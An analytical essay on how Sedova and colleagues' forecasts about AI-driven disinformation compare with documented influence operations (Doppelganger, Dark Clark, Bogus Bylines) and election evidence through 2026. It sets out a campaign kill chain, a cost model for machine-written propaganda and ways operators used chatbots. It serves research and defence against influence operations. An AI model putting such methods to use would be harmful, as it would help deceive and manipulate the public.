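# How Katerina Sedova's Warnings about AI Disinformation Have Held Up since ChatGPT

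## What Sedova and her co-authors forecast between 2021 and 2023

Katerina Sedova is a disinformation analyst who co-wrote three studies between 2021 and 2023 on how AI might change propaganda. She was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) when she worked on them, and left for the US government before the third appeared. According to her Atlantic Council profile page, *Katerina Sedova*, she later coordinated State Department efforts against Russian information manipulation, with a wartime tour at the embassy in Kyiv. The forecasts in all three studies were joint work, and she was lead author of only the second.

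The studies examined influence operations, which the third study, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), defines as covert or deceptive efforts to sway the opinions of a target audience. Such operations can use true messages as well as false ones. Disinformation is a narrower term for false or misleading information that someone deliberately spreads. A language model is an AI system that writes text in response to a prompt. When Sedova's team began, the best-known example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled in 2020. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that let propagandists try what the studies described without any technical skill.

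Critics, chiefly Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, have since argued that such fears were overblown. Sedova and her co-authors made some firm claims and some loose ones, and left other questions open, so whether the criticism is fair to them depends on what they committed to in each case.

### GPT-3 at six propaganda tasks

Sedova, Ben Buchanan, then director of CSET's CyberAI Project, and other co-authors published the first study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021. OpenAI had given the researchers free access to GPT-3, which the public could not yet use. According to CSET, they examined how much a human-machine team could do, with a person prompting the model and then selecting and editing its output. They tried six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

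| Task | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | GPT-3 excelled with little human involvement |
| Narrative elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | GPT-3 did well, and consistently so after fine-tuning (extra training on examples) |
| Narrative manipulation | Rewriting a news article to fit a different worldview | GPT-3 did reasonably well with little oversight, though the test was small |
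| Narrative seeding | Inventing stories that could start a conspiracy theory like QAnon | GPT-3 easily imitated QAnon's style; the response of potential followers remained unclear |
| Narrative wedging | Messages for particular racial, religious or other groups, meant to prompt action or deepen divisions | A human-machine team produced credible messages in minutes; GPT-3 fell into stereotypes and racist language |
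| Narrative persuasion | Messages meant to change people's views, some of them fitted to the reader's politics | A human-machine team wrote messages on two foreign-policy issues that shifted answers in a survey |

Most of these results are the researchers' own judgements of how good the text was. They showed the messages to an audience and measured the response only for the last task, so the study is much better evidence of what GPT-3 could write than of how its writing would affect readers. Within that limit, the finding was fairly strong. GPT-3 tended to lose the thread of a story and drift towards extreme views, but the team thought these faults mattered less in disinformation than elsewhere. They also considered their results a low-end estimate, since a real adversary would have more money and fewer scruples.

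Sedova and her co-authors expected AI to assist human propagandists rather than replace them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* quoted their view that no existing autonomous system could take over all the work of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that ran a social media campaign around the 2016 US election. They imagined that senior managers, instead of supervising teams of writers, would instruct a model, read its output and pick the most promising pieces. Buchanan told Axios that the main benefit was scale, because operators could try many variants of a message and see which one caught on.

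The team concluded that their study showed the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated campaigns. They judged that China and Russia could certainly deploy a system for such campaigns, and could almost certainly train one, but that it was hard to know whether either country would choose to.

In the tests, GPT-3's text was so hard to distinguish from human writing that trying to establish who or what had written a message looked like a poor defence. CSET's authors therefore recommended targeting the infrastructure that carries a campaign's messages, such as fake social media accounts. Buchanan also expected open-source versions of GPT-3 to emerge eventually, which would make OpenAI's control over its own model matter much less.

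### RICHDATA and the rest of the campaign

The second study, *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, appeared in two parts in December 2021 and covered everything a propagandist has to do, not only writing. Its first part set out RICHDATA, a model of the stages of a disinformation campaign. Sedova's team called it a "kill chain", a military term for the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. A defender can try to break the chain at any step.

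The Information Professionals Association's *CSET Study Unveils "RICHDATA" Disinformation Kill Chain* counts seven stages, which CSET explains as follows:

- Reconnaissance: operators study the environment and the audience they want to manipulate.
- Infrastructure: they assemble believable personas, social media accounts and groups to carry their stories.
- Content: they produce a steady flow of posts, articles, memes, photos and videos.
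- Deployment: they release this material onto the internet.
- Amplification: bots, platform algorithms and social-engineering techniques spread it.
- Sustained engagement: operators draw in unwitting users through trolling, which the team compared to hand-to-hand combat.
- Actualisation: the operation changes minds, or moves people to act.

The GPT-3 tests had mostly concerned the content stage. In the second part, Sedova and her co-authors looked at what AI could do at the other stages. Machine learning could find patterns in personal data and help operators choose their targets. Deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI, could help them impersonate people. Language models paired with human operators "may soon" let automated accounts pass for human and troll people with tailored messages.

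CSET's December study described the use of AI in disinformation campaigns as "already underway" and a future of AI-powered campaigns as "likely inevitable". This was a firmer verdict than the "not inevitability" of the May study, but the two are compatible because the May study concerned automated writing, while the December study covered every use of machine learning, including uses that were already common.

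The team added that this future "might not be altogether disruptive if societies act now". Among many other actions, they wanted platforms and Congress to make it harder for hostile actors to get user data, chatbots to be labeled, and governments and companies to build an early warning system for disinformation campaigns. They also wanted Congress to discourage candidates for office from using AI tools supplied by influence-for-hire firms, which run influence operations for clients. The forecast is hard to test because it depends on whether societies act. If little disruption follows, the countermeasures may have worked, or the threat may have been small from the start.

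### Seven predicted changes

The third study's claims are easier to check. It grew out of a yearlong collaboration between OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, and drew on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. Sedova and her five co-authors organised their predictions with Camille François's ABC framework, which divides an influence operation into actors, behaviour and content. The division is useful because an operation can deceive even when one element is genuine, as when fake accounts promote an article that a real activist wrote.

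Goldstein and colleagues predicted seven changes. The first two concern actors, the next three behaviour and the last two content.

1. More actors, and more varied ones, run influence operations, because propaganda costs less to produce.
2. Influence-for-hire firms play a larger role, because automated writing gives them a competitive advantage.
3. Campaigns grow in scale, because operators can automate the writing.
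4. Existing tactics become cheaper. An example is testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others.
5. New tactics appear, such as chatbots that work on their targets one at a time.
6. Messages become more credible and persuasive, especially where the propagandists know little of their audience's language or culture.
7. Propaganda becomes harder to discover, because a model can word the same message differently every time.

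The evidence for these forecasts was uneven. For the first, the authors could cite people who had already done something similar on their own. One researcher had trained a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there in three days. In 2019 a Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Both cases show that one person could flood a forum, but not how many political actors had wanted to do so and been unable to.

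The second prediction rested partly on a loophole. An AI company can refuse to serve a propagandist, but a marketing firm has many legitimate uses for a language model and would probably get access, and a political client could then hire that firm.

In discussing scale, Sedova and her co-authors cited a field experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often than the students', and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

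They were more tentative about personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. A model could write a separate article for every combination of age, sex and region, which no staff of human writers could do. They left open how much more persuasive a tailored article would be than a single good one, and therefore whether tailoring would be worth the trouble.

The seventh prediction had the best historical support. Investigators have often caught operations through copypasta, identical or near-identical text posted by many accounts. Longer texts have given operators away too. Russian military intelligence ran a front called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. An editor who had received one of their articles noticed, asked questions and got an odd reply. The IRA later hired unsuspecting freelancers to write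 for its own front publications, and some of them looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model would have let the operators avoid both the plagiarism and the freelancers. The prediction is hard to confirm, because the operations that would best support it are the ones nobody has found.

### The cost argument

Several of the seven changes depend on the claim that a model makes propaganda cheaper, and the authors backed it with a short calculation. Suppose a propagandist wants n usable posts. The symbols are:

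- w, the hourly wage;
- L_h, the number of posts a person can write in an hour;
- L_r, the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour;
- c, the cost of generating one post with the model;
- p, the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use.

Writing the posts by hand takes n/L_h hours, so it costs

nw/L_h.

With a model, the propagandist needs n/p drafts to end up with n usable posts. Each draft costs c to generate and w/L_r in a reviewer's time, which gives

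(n/p)(c + w/L_r).

For somebody who uses a public model, or who spreads the expense of training one over many campaigns, c is close to zero. Drop it, cancel n and w from both sides, and the model is the cheaper option whenever

L_r/L_h > 1/p.

If it takes n drafts on average to get one usable post, reviewing a draft has to be more than n times as fast as writing a post.

In an invented example, a propagandist needs 1,000 posts and pays a writer $15 an hour to produce 10 posts an hour. The job takes 100 hours and costs $1,500. If a model writes the drafts and a quarter are usable, a reviewer on the same wage who reads 100 drafts an hour has to read 4,000, which takes 40 hours and costs $600. If only one draft in ten is usable, the reviewer has to read 10,000, which takes 100 hours and costs as much as hiring the writer.

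Micah Musser, one of the six authors, later put reported figures into a fuller version of the model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). He collected press reports on Russian troll operations, which implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post costs about 44 cents on average. Assuming that people review posts two to ten times as fast as they write them, Musser found that a language model pays for itself, on average, once about 25% of its output is usable. If 75% is usable, an operator would save more than $3 million over ten million posts, or about two-thirds of the cost of having people write them.

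The speed of review is the least certain number. The range Musser chose roughly matches what studies of programmers using AI code suggestions imply, but choosing between snippets of code may not be like choosing between fake tweets. Still, the break-even point is low enough that the conclusion would hold even if the range were quite wrong.

I'd put more weight on a different limitation, which is that the formula leaves out the cost of reaching an audience.

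## Influence operations caught using language models

Reaching an audience was the hard part for the first operations that OpenAI caught. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) covered five operations whose accounts the company had banned over the previous three months. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel, ran the fifth. A shorter accompanying post, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), listed what each had used OpenAI's models for.

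| Operation | Origin | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Fixing code for a Telegram bot; short political comments in Russian and English |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines |
| Spamouflage | China | Research on social media activity; posts in several languages; fixing code |
| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Writing and translating long articles, headlines and website tags |
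| Zero Zeno | STOIC, Israel | Articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and websites |

Sedova and her co-authors expected models to assist propagandists rather than replace them, and OpenAI's findings matched. All five operations mixed machine-written text with older kinds of material. Doppelganger posted generated comments alongside years-old memes. Some of the help was clerical, such as changing double quotation marks to single ones in a list. OpenAI concluded that the operators had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone, which supports the forecasts about scale and cost.

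The extra text did not bring more readers. Very few of Bad Grammar's comments got a like or a reply, and its operators exchanged private messages with someone who was apparently a cryptocurrency scammer. Spamouflage posted criticism of a Chinese dissident and then generated all the replies itself. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that a model does not help with distribution, and that operators struggle if they cannot put their content in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

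The five cases were weaker support for the forecast that a larger and more varied set of actors would take up propaganda, because only Bad Grammar was a new discovery. Investigators had known about Doppelganger, Spamouflage and IUVM for years, and other researchers had already written about STOIC's campaign.

### How the impact scale works

OpenAI rates operations on a six-step impact scale that Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. He called it the Breakout Scale. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by how many platforms and communities they spread through, and by whether they get beyond social media:

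1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads through one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat its claims.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It brings about a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

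None of the five operations of 2024 rated above 2, and Bad Grammar rated 1. A later Iranian operation also rated 1. Its posts typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI.

The scale suits operations meant to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that it works less well for those that do not need wide exposure. An operation to mislead a dozen officials, or to frighten one exile into silence, could succeed completely and still rate 1. The rating also records the furthest point an operation reached, so one politician's remark can raise it several steps even if everything else the operation did went unnoticed.

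Meta, which runs the platforms where much of this material appears, said in May 2024 that several networks it had recently removed used AI to make images, video and text, but that this had not affected its ability to disrupt them, KQED reported. By August 2026 Meta was finding AI in virtually every influence network it took down. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes one of these, an Iranian network of 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and posted memes, some of them made with AI. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram meme pages. Meta called the reach "moderate", which is unusually wide for a state-backed campaign. AI probably accounts for little of that reach, since such campaigns relied on memes long before they used AI. None of the politicians and news outlets that the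 operators invited to collaborate accepted.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI published its first high ratings in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The company rated a Russian operation 5, the highest rating it had ever given, and an Iranian one 4.

OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark after Mia Clark, an invented woman presented as the head of the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre posed as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Its operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but they also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

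The operators used Clark's name to hire real researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work, as Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre. The staff wrote most of the original material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

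Goldstein, Sedova and their colleagues forecast in 2023 that a language model would spare operators the risk of hiring unsuspecting freelancers, but Dark Clark's operators had far better models than GPT-3 and still hired strangers. The most likely explanation is that the staff supplied more than text. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they interviewed experts. A research centre with actual researchers is also a more convincing front than a website full of generated articles.

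The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. These covered wage scales and hiring and firing decisions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). In some reports, the operators exaggerated or took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against what had appeared in public.

The claim behind the rating of 5 proved true. In May 2026 the operators posed as a regional education authority and wrote to schools in Peru from a fake email address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. These were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held one. A Peruvian outlet covered the event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning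 entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

AI explains little of this. Forging an email from an official body is an old trick, and teachers, journalists and a politician spread the story from Lima to Brussels. AI probably mattered more in some of the operation's other activities. The operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. During protests in Bolivia, they released a clip of a supposed employee of the state water company claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. But fakes made with AI were a minority of the operators' work, and OpenAI thought the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

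OpenAI can only see what people do with its own models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI mostly did not observe Dark Clark's operators using its models to create campaign content. The operators may have made some of that content with another company's model.

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, supports the forecasts better. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and got almost 100 articles published or syndicated in about a dozen mostly small or medium-sized outlets that covered international affairs. They gave ChatGPT instructions in Persian and used it to polish long articles and draft pitches to editors. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that models would help most where propagandists know little of their audience's language, and this seems to have happened here. Darren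 Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write prose that legitimate outlets would publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do a few years earlier.

The number of articles slightly overstates the operation's success. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 of them under four of the invented names, but the American site Daily Kos carried posts only in a community section where anyone can publish without prior review. It is also unclear how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the stories often drew few comments or reactions, and the batches of social media comments the operators generated also got little attention.

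OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The Iranian and Russian operations both used other people's audiences. AI improved the Iranians' chances of reaching one by making their articles good enough for an editor to accept, while the Russians relied largely on fraud and hiring.

### Governments and hired firms

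The forecast about influence-for-hire firms has some support. STOIC was one such firm, and OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of another, which it could not identify. A third possible case is Sneer Review, a Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the social media analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) followed accounts on X that used the same tactic. The accounts took pro-China, anti-China and pro-Russian positions, and some supported India's ruling party, which suggested to the researchers that a commercial operator was serving several clients at once.

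Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe something more ambitious, a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, according to Lawfare. Graphika's analysts had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign by November 2025, so the documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wants to sell than of what it can do.

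State propagandists have also used models for work that never appears in a post or an article. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, cites an example from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Iranian state propagandists used Claude, the company's model, to help write the doctrine that guides their influence campaigns, and also in planning the funeral of the Supreme Leader. Like Dark Clark's memos, this is office work, which the 2021 GPT-3 experiments did not cover. It could make an organisation more efficient without changing anything an outside researcher would think to measure.

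There is much less evidence of newcomers. Most of the operations that investigators could attribute belonged to governments, or contractors close to them, that had already run influence operations. Amateurs may be harder to notice, or companies may be less likely to report on them when they do, so their absence from these reports is only weak evidence that they stayed away.

### One website before and after

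*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack and colleagues, including Linvill, offers a rough comparison of the same propagandists' work before and after they began using a language model. It examines DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site had been copying articles from other publications, and in September 2023 it began using one of OpenAI's models to rewrite them.

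The researchers compared articles from before and after the change. After it, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from both periods, and found that the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is the best evidence for the forecast about scale, because it does not depend on what an AI company chose to disclose. But it covers a single site, and the operators may have expanded for other reasons at about the time they adopted the model. The survey also showed the articles to people who would probably never have seen them otherwise, so it does not measure how many readers the extra output attracted.

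Graphika's analysts compared a set of documented operations with the January 2023 predictions. They also found that campaigns had become faster and larger, but they were more critical of the content, which was often poor and reached few people outside the networks that posted it. They called the expectation of more sophisticated and convincing operations "largely overstated". CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to plagiarise, translate and edit news stories, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts got minimal engagement.

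Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, fits the verdict of *Cheap Tricks* less well than the other cases. By 2023 it had published more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers and gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Graphika's analysts discount these figures because the videos attracted few comments, and those probably came from fake accounts. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but many people watch videos without commenting. *Cheap Tricks* also came out almost a year before OpenAI reported on Bogus Bylines, an operation whose articles several editors accepted.

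### Have operations become harder to discover?

Goldstein and colleagues expected models to make propaganda harder to discover, because operators would no longer need to post the same text repeatedly. This looks right for careful operators. Bogus Bylines placed articles from July 2025 until October 2026. It continued even after one of its invented authors, "Michael Harrison", was exposed in March 2026, when Meta shut down an Iranian campaign, as Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out.

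A surprising number of operators are careless. Bad Grammar posted messages in which the model refused requests. CopyCop left prompts in its articles and ran nearly identical headlines on several sites. Others have access to a model but do not use it to disguise copied text. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose Russian promoters used ChatGPT, but had not used OpenAI's models to write the institute's website. The company checked 36 articles published under experts' names and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The same kind of plagiarism had exposed Russian fronts years earlier, and a language model could have disguised it in minutes.

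Investigators also have clues that do not depend on wording. Martin reported for The Record that Meta found one Iranian network by its accounts' coordinated behaviour and their links to operations Meta already knew about. Sedova and her co-authors gave similar advice in 2021, when they recommended targeting a campaign's infrastructure.

The 2023 forecast missed how much operators would tell the model. Anyone who uses ChatGPT leaves a record with OpenAI, and Dark Clark's record included staffing plans and boasts to head office. Outside investigators would normally need a leak to get such documents. The hired researchers, who were expected to be the weak point of this kind of front, seem to have suspected nothing. Linvill said the operators had used AI as a shortcut, like many other people at work, and that it "helped get them caught".

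But a provider can catch only its own customers, and operators move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor the company had banned in 2024 who turned out to be behind an operation that Anthropic later exposed. Each company had seen part of what the actor was doing. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, there may be no provider watching. Buchanan had expected such models to weaken OpenAI's control, and many now exist. GoLaxy's public platform works with one of them, DeepSeek-R1, according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

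Company reports therefore over-represent operators who were willing to type their plans into an American company's chatbot, and these may well be the less careful ones. A long run of low ratings shows that such operators mostly failed to find an audience, but it is much weaker evidence about those who ran their own models and covered their tracks. So the forecast about discovery holds when outsiders have only the text to go on, but not when operators use a commercial service that monitors its accounts. There is hardly any evidence about other operators, and there may never be much.

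Renée DiResta, one of Sedova's five co-authors on the 2023 study, published an article on the subject on October 5, 2026, three days before OpenAI published its account of Dark Clark. According to Lawfare's summary, the article found that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains in question. This assessment of quality is more favourable than Graphika's, and Bogus Bylines supports it. The impact scale cannot show whether the campaigns change opinion, because it tracks who repeated a claim, not who believed it.

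## Elections since 2024 and the argument that the fears were overblown

Many of the loudest warnings about AI propaganda concerned elections, where a change of opinion ought eventually to show up in votes. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to those warnings before the crowded election year of 2024, and expected modest effects at best. They addressed three fears about misinformation, meaning false or misleading information whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose: that AI would increase its quantity, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

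### Why more and better fakes might not matter

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful online and usually free, while good journalism is often paywalled. Yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These people have no better access to it than anyone else, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country, but are more popular in more corrupt ones. Language models don't give people more time to read, so most of the misinformation they add will go unread.

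This is a good answer to the fear that AI will drown out the truth online, but it applies less well to operations that place their material where people already read. People could come across the Bogus Bylines articles without looking for propaganda, because editors had published them as ordinary journalism.

Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that Photoshop had made convincing fakes easy to make long before generative AI, but propagandists often used cruder images, which can look more authentic than polished ones. Most people also get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would be unlikely to see the better fakes that AI makes possible.

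They also calculated that, because people consume far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to gain as much reading. Suppose someone reads 1,000 news stories, of which 10 are misleading. If AI makes reliable stories 1% more appealing, and reading rises in proportion, this person reads about ten more of them. Misleading stories would have to become about 100% more appealing to gain as many. If 50 of the 1,000 stories are misleading, they would have to become about 19% more appealing. The multiplier is the ratio of reliable to misleading stories read, so a range of 20 to 100 implies that misinformation makes up roughly 1% to 5% of the news people read.

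But this is a demanding test. If misleading stories became 10% more appealing and reliable ones 1%, the reader in the first example would read one more misleading story and about ten more reliable ones, yet misinformation would make up a larger share of the total than before. The average also doesn't show the small group who consume most of the misinformation, and they may be the people an influence operation is meant to reach.

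Two of the three critics, Simon and Altay (2025), later made a small concession in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They assume that cheaper production helps the makers of misinformation proportionally more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to lose. They still doubt that this matters much in elections, because a crude fake is usually good enough for people who already like its message.

The third fear was personalisation. A model can write a different message for every voter, but someone still has to pay to get each message to the right person, and Simon, Altay and Mercier saw that cost as the real constraint. They also cited studies in which targeted political advertising had small effects that depended heavily on context. Sedova and her co-authors had left open whether tailoring would be worth the effort, so the two sides were closer on this point than the word "overblown" suggests.

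### Whom the critics were answering

*Misinformation reloaded* lists "Goldstein et al. (2023)" among its sources for the fear about quality. This is *Can AI write persuasive propaganda?*, which Josh Goldstein wrote with four other people. Goldstein was also the first author of the study Sedova co-wrote, but none of her three studies appears in the bibliography. Most of the warnings that Simon, Altay and Mercier collected came from news and opinion articles. Some of these were far more dramatic than anything CSET published, including one with the phrase "tech-enabled Armageddon".

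The critics acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Dark Clark's operators worked in Peru and Bolivia, outside the group of countries this evidence covers best.

In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might pose as people on social media, form relationships with their targets and then feed them misinformation. Yet this is close to one of the seven changes that Goldstein, Sedova and their colleagues had predicted, in which chatbots try to influence their targets one at a time.

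Simon and Altay argued in 2025 that even long-term romantic partners seldom seem to change each other's politics by argument, so a chatbot companion is unlikely to do better. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change. A propagandist could aim a chatbot at people who disagree or are undecided.

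### What investigators counted in 2024

*Don't Panic (Yet)* is also the critics' review of what happened in 2024. Simon and Altay drew together existing academic studies, tallies by fact-checkers and researchers, and journalists' retrospectives, without collecting new data. Several of the tallies measure how much of the misinformation in circulation involved AI.

| Sample | AI-generated part |
|---|---|
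| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, from a collection of 2 million messages | Fewer than two dozen, or about 1% |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during elections worldwide | Less than 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Items that professional fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| US election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |

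Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these cases had meaningfully affected the results, but noted that people had used AI to stir up hatred against politicians.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from around the world that WIRED had collected. About half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for misinformation explains more than supply. They had argued before the elections that distribution was the main bottleneck for influence operations.

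The best-known American case was a robocall that thousands of New Hampshire voters received two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. An AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, had commissioned the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

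The call fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account fairly well. A human impressionist could have recorded the same message, and Kramer still needed a telephone company to deliver it. The call alarmed lawmakers far more than it seems to have affected voters. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns.

Slovakia's 2023 election is a harder case for the argument that the fears were overblown. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip that seemed to show the pro-European candidate plotting electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian opponent won. Researchers cited by Simon and Altay attribute the result mainly to distrust of institutions and already widespread pro-Russian feeling. That is plausible, but nobody can test how the election would have gone without the clip.

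### How far the counts bear on Sedova's forecasts

Most of these counts cover images, audio and video, but the 2023 study by Goldstein and colleagues is about text. Fact-checkers can often recognise a synthetic voice or a fabricated picture, but a false sentence looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The GPT-3 experiments of 2021 had already pointed to this problem. The Turing researchers could have counted every viral deepfake in Britain and still missed an operation that used a model to write its comments and articles.

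The percentages also depend on which claims fact-checkers choose to examine. They tend to pick claims that many people have seen, so a campaign of thousands of little-read posts would barely affect the percentages. This matters little to the critics, who think that unread posts do no harm, but it is a serious defect when the percentages are used to test a forecast of how much propaganda operators would produce.

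US intelligence agencies were better placed to detect AI-generated text. They said in September 2024, in a statement that Simon and Altay quote, that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but had not revolutionised them. This supports the forecasts about scale and cost, and contradicts only forecasts of a revolution.

The main forecasts in Sedova and her co-authors' three studies did not include AI deciding an election. Six of the seven changes they predicted in 2023 concern who runs influence operations, how the operations work and how easily investigators find them. Only the prediction that messages would become more credible and persuasive deals much with the audience, and more persuasive messages can still change very few votes. An election with no visible AI effect is therefore consistent with most of their forecasts.

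If AI had swayed voters in large numbers, some trace would probably have appeared even in poor data, so the lack of one counts against the stronger public warnings. Those warnings came from experts as well as headline writers. Simon and Altay cite an expert working group whose members all admitted, at their last meeting, that they had expected generative AI to play a bigger part in the 2024 elections.

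Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects from AI content but not subtle ones. They also allow that such content could have more influence where few other messages circulate, so findings from national campaigns may not apply to small local ones.

### The midterms of November 2026

Another weakness of the 2024 record is that American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising until the next cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI by early September. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the project raised its count in October to 220 ads and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, and said this was "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.

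Political campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made ads by October (Rogelberg, 2026), and the total reported after the 2026 midterms was $187 million (Deck, 2026). Deck reported that Republican-affiliated groups had run 90% of the ads. According to Rogelberg, more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The Express Tribune (2026) described an ad that did disclose its use of AI, in small type in the lower right-hand corner.

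Campaigns spent the $187 million on promoting the ads. AI can make a video cheap to produce, but a campaign still has to pay to reach an audience, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued. The sum is also small compared with Simon and Altay's figure of more than $15 billion for the whole 2024 cycle.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) concluded that the ads had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

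One victory is weak evidence, since a candidate can win despite an ad that lost him votes. A more convincing reason to doubt that the ads mattered is that ordinary political advertising has so little effect. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. AI-made ads would have to be much more effective than human-made ones to make a visible difference to an election result.

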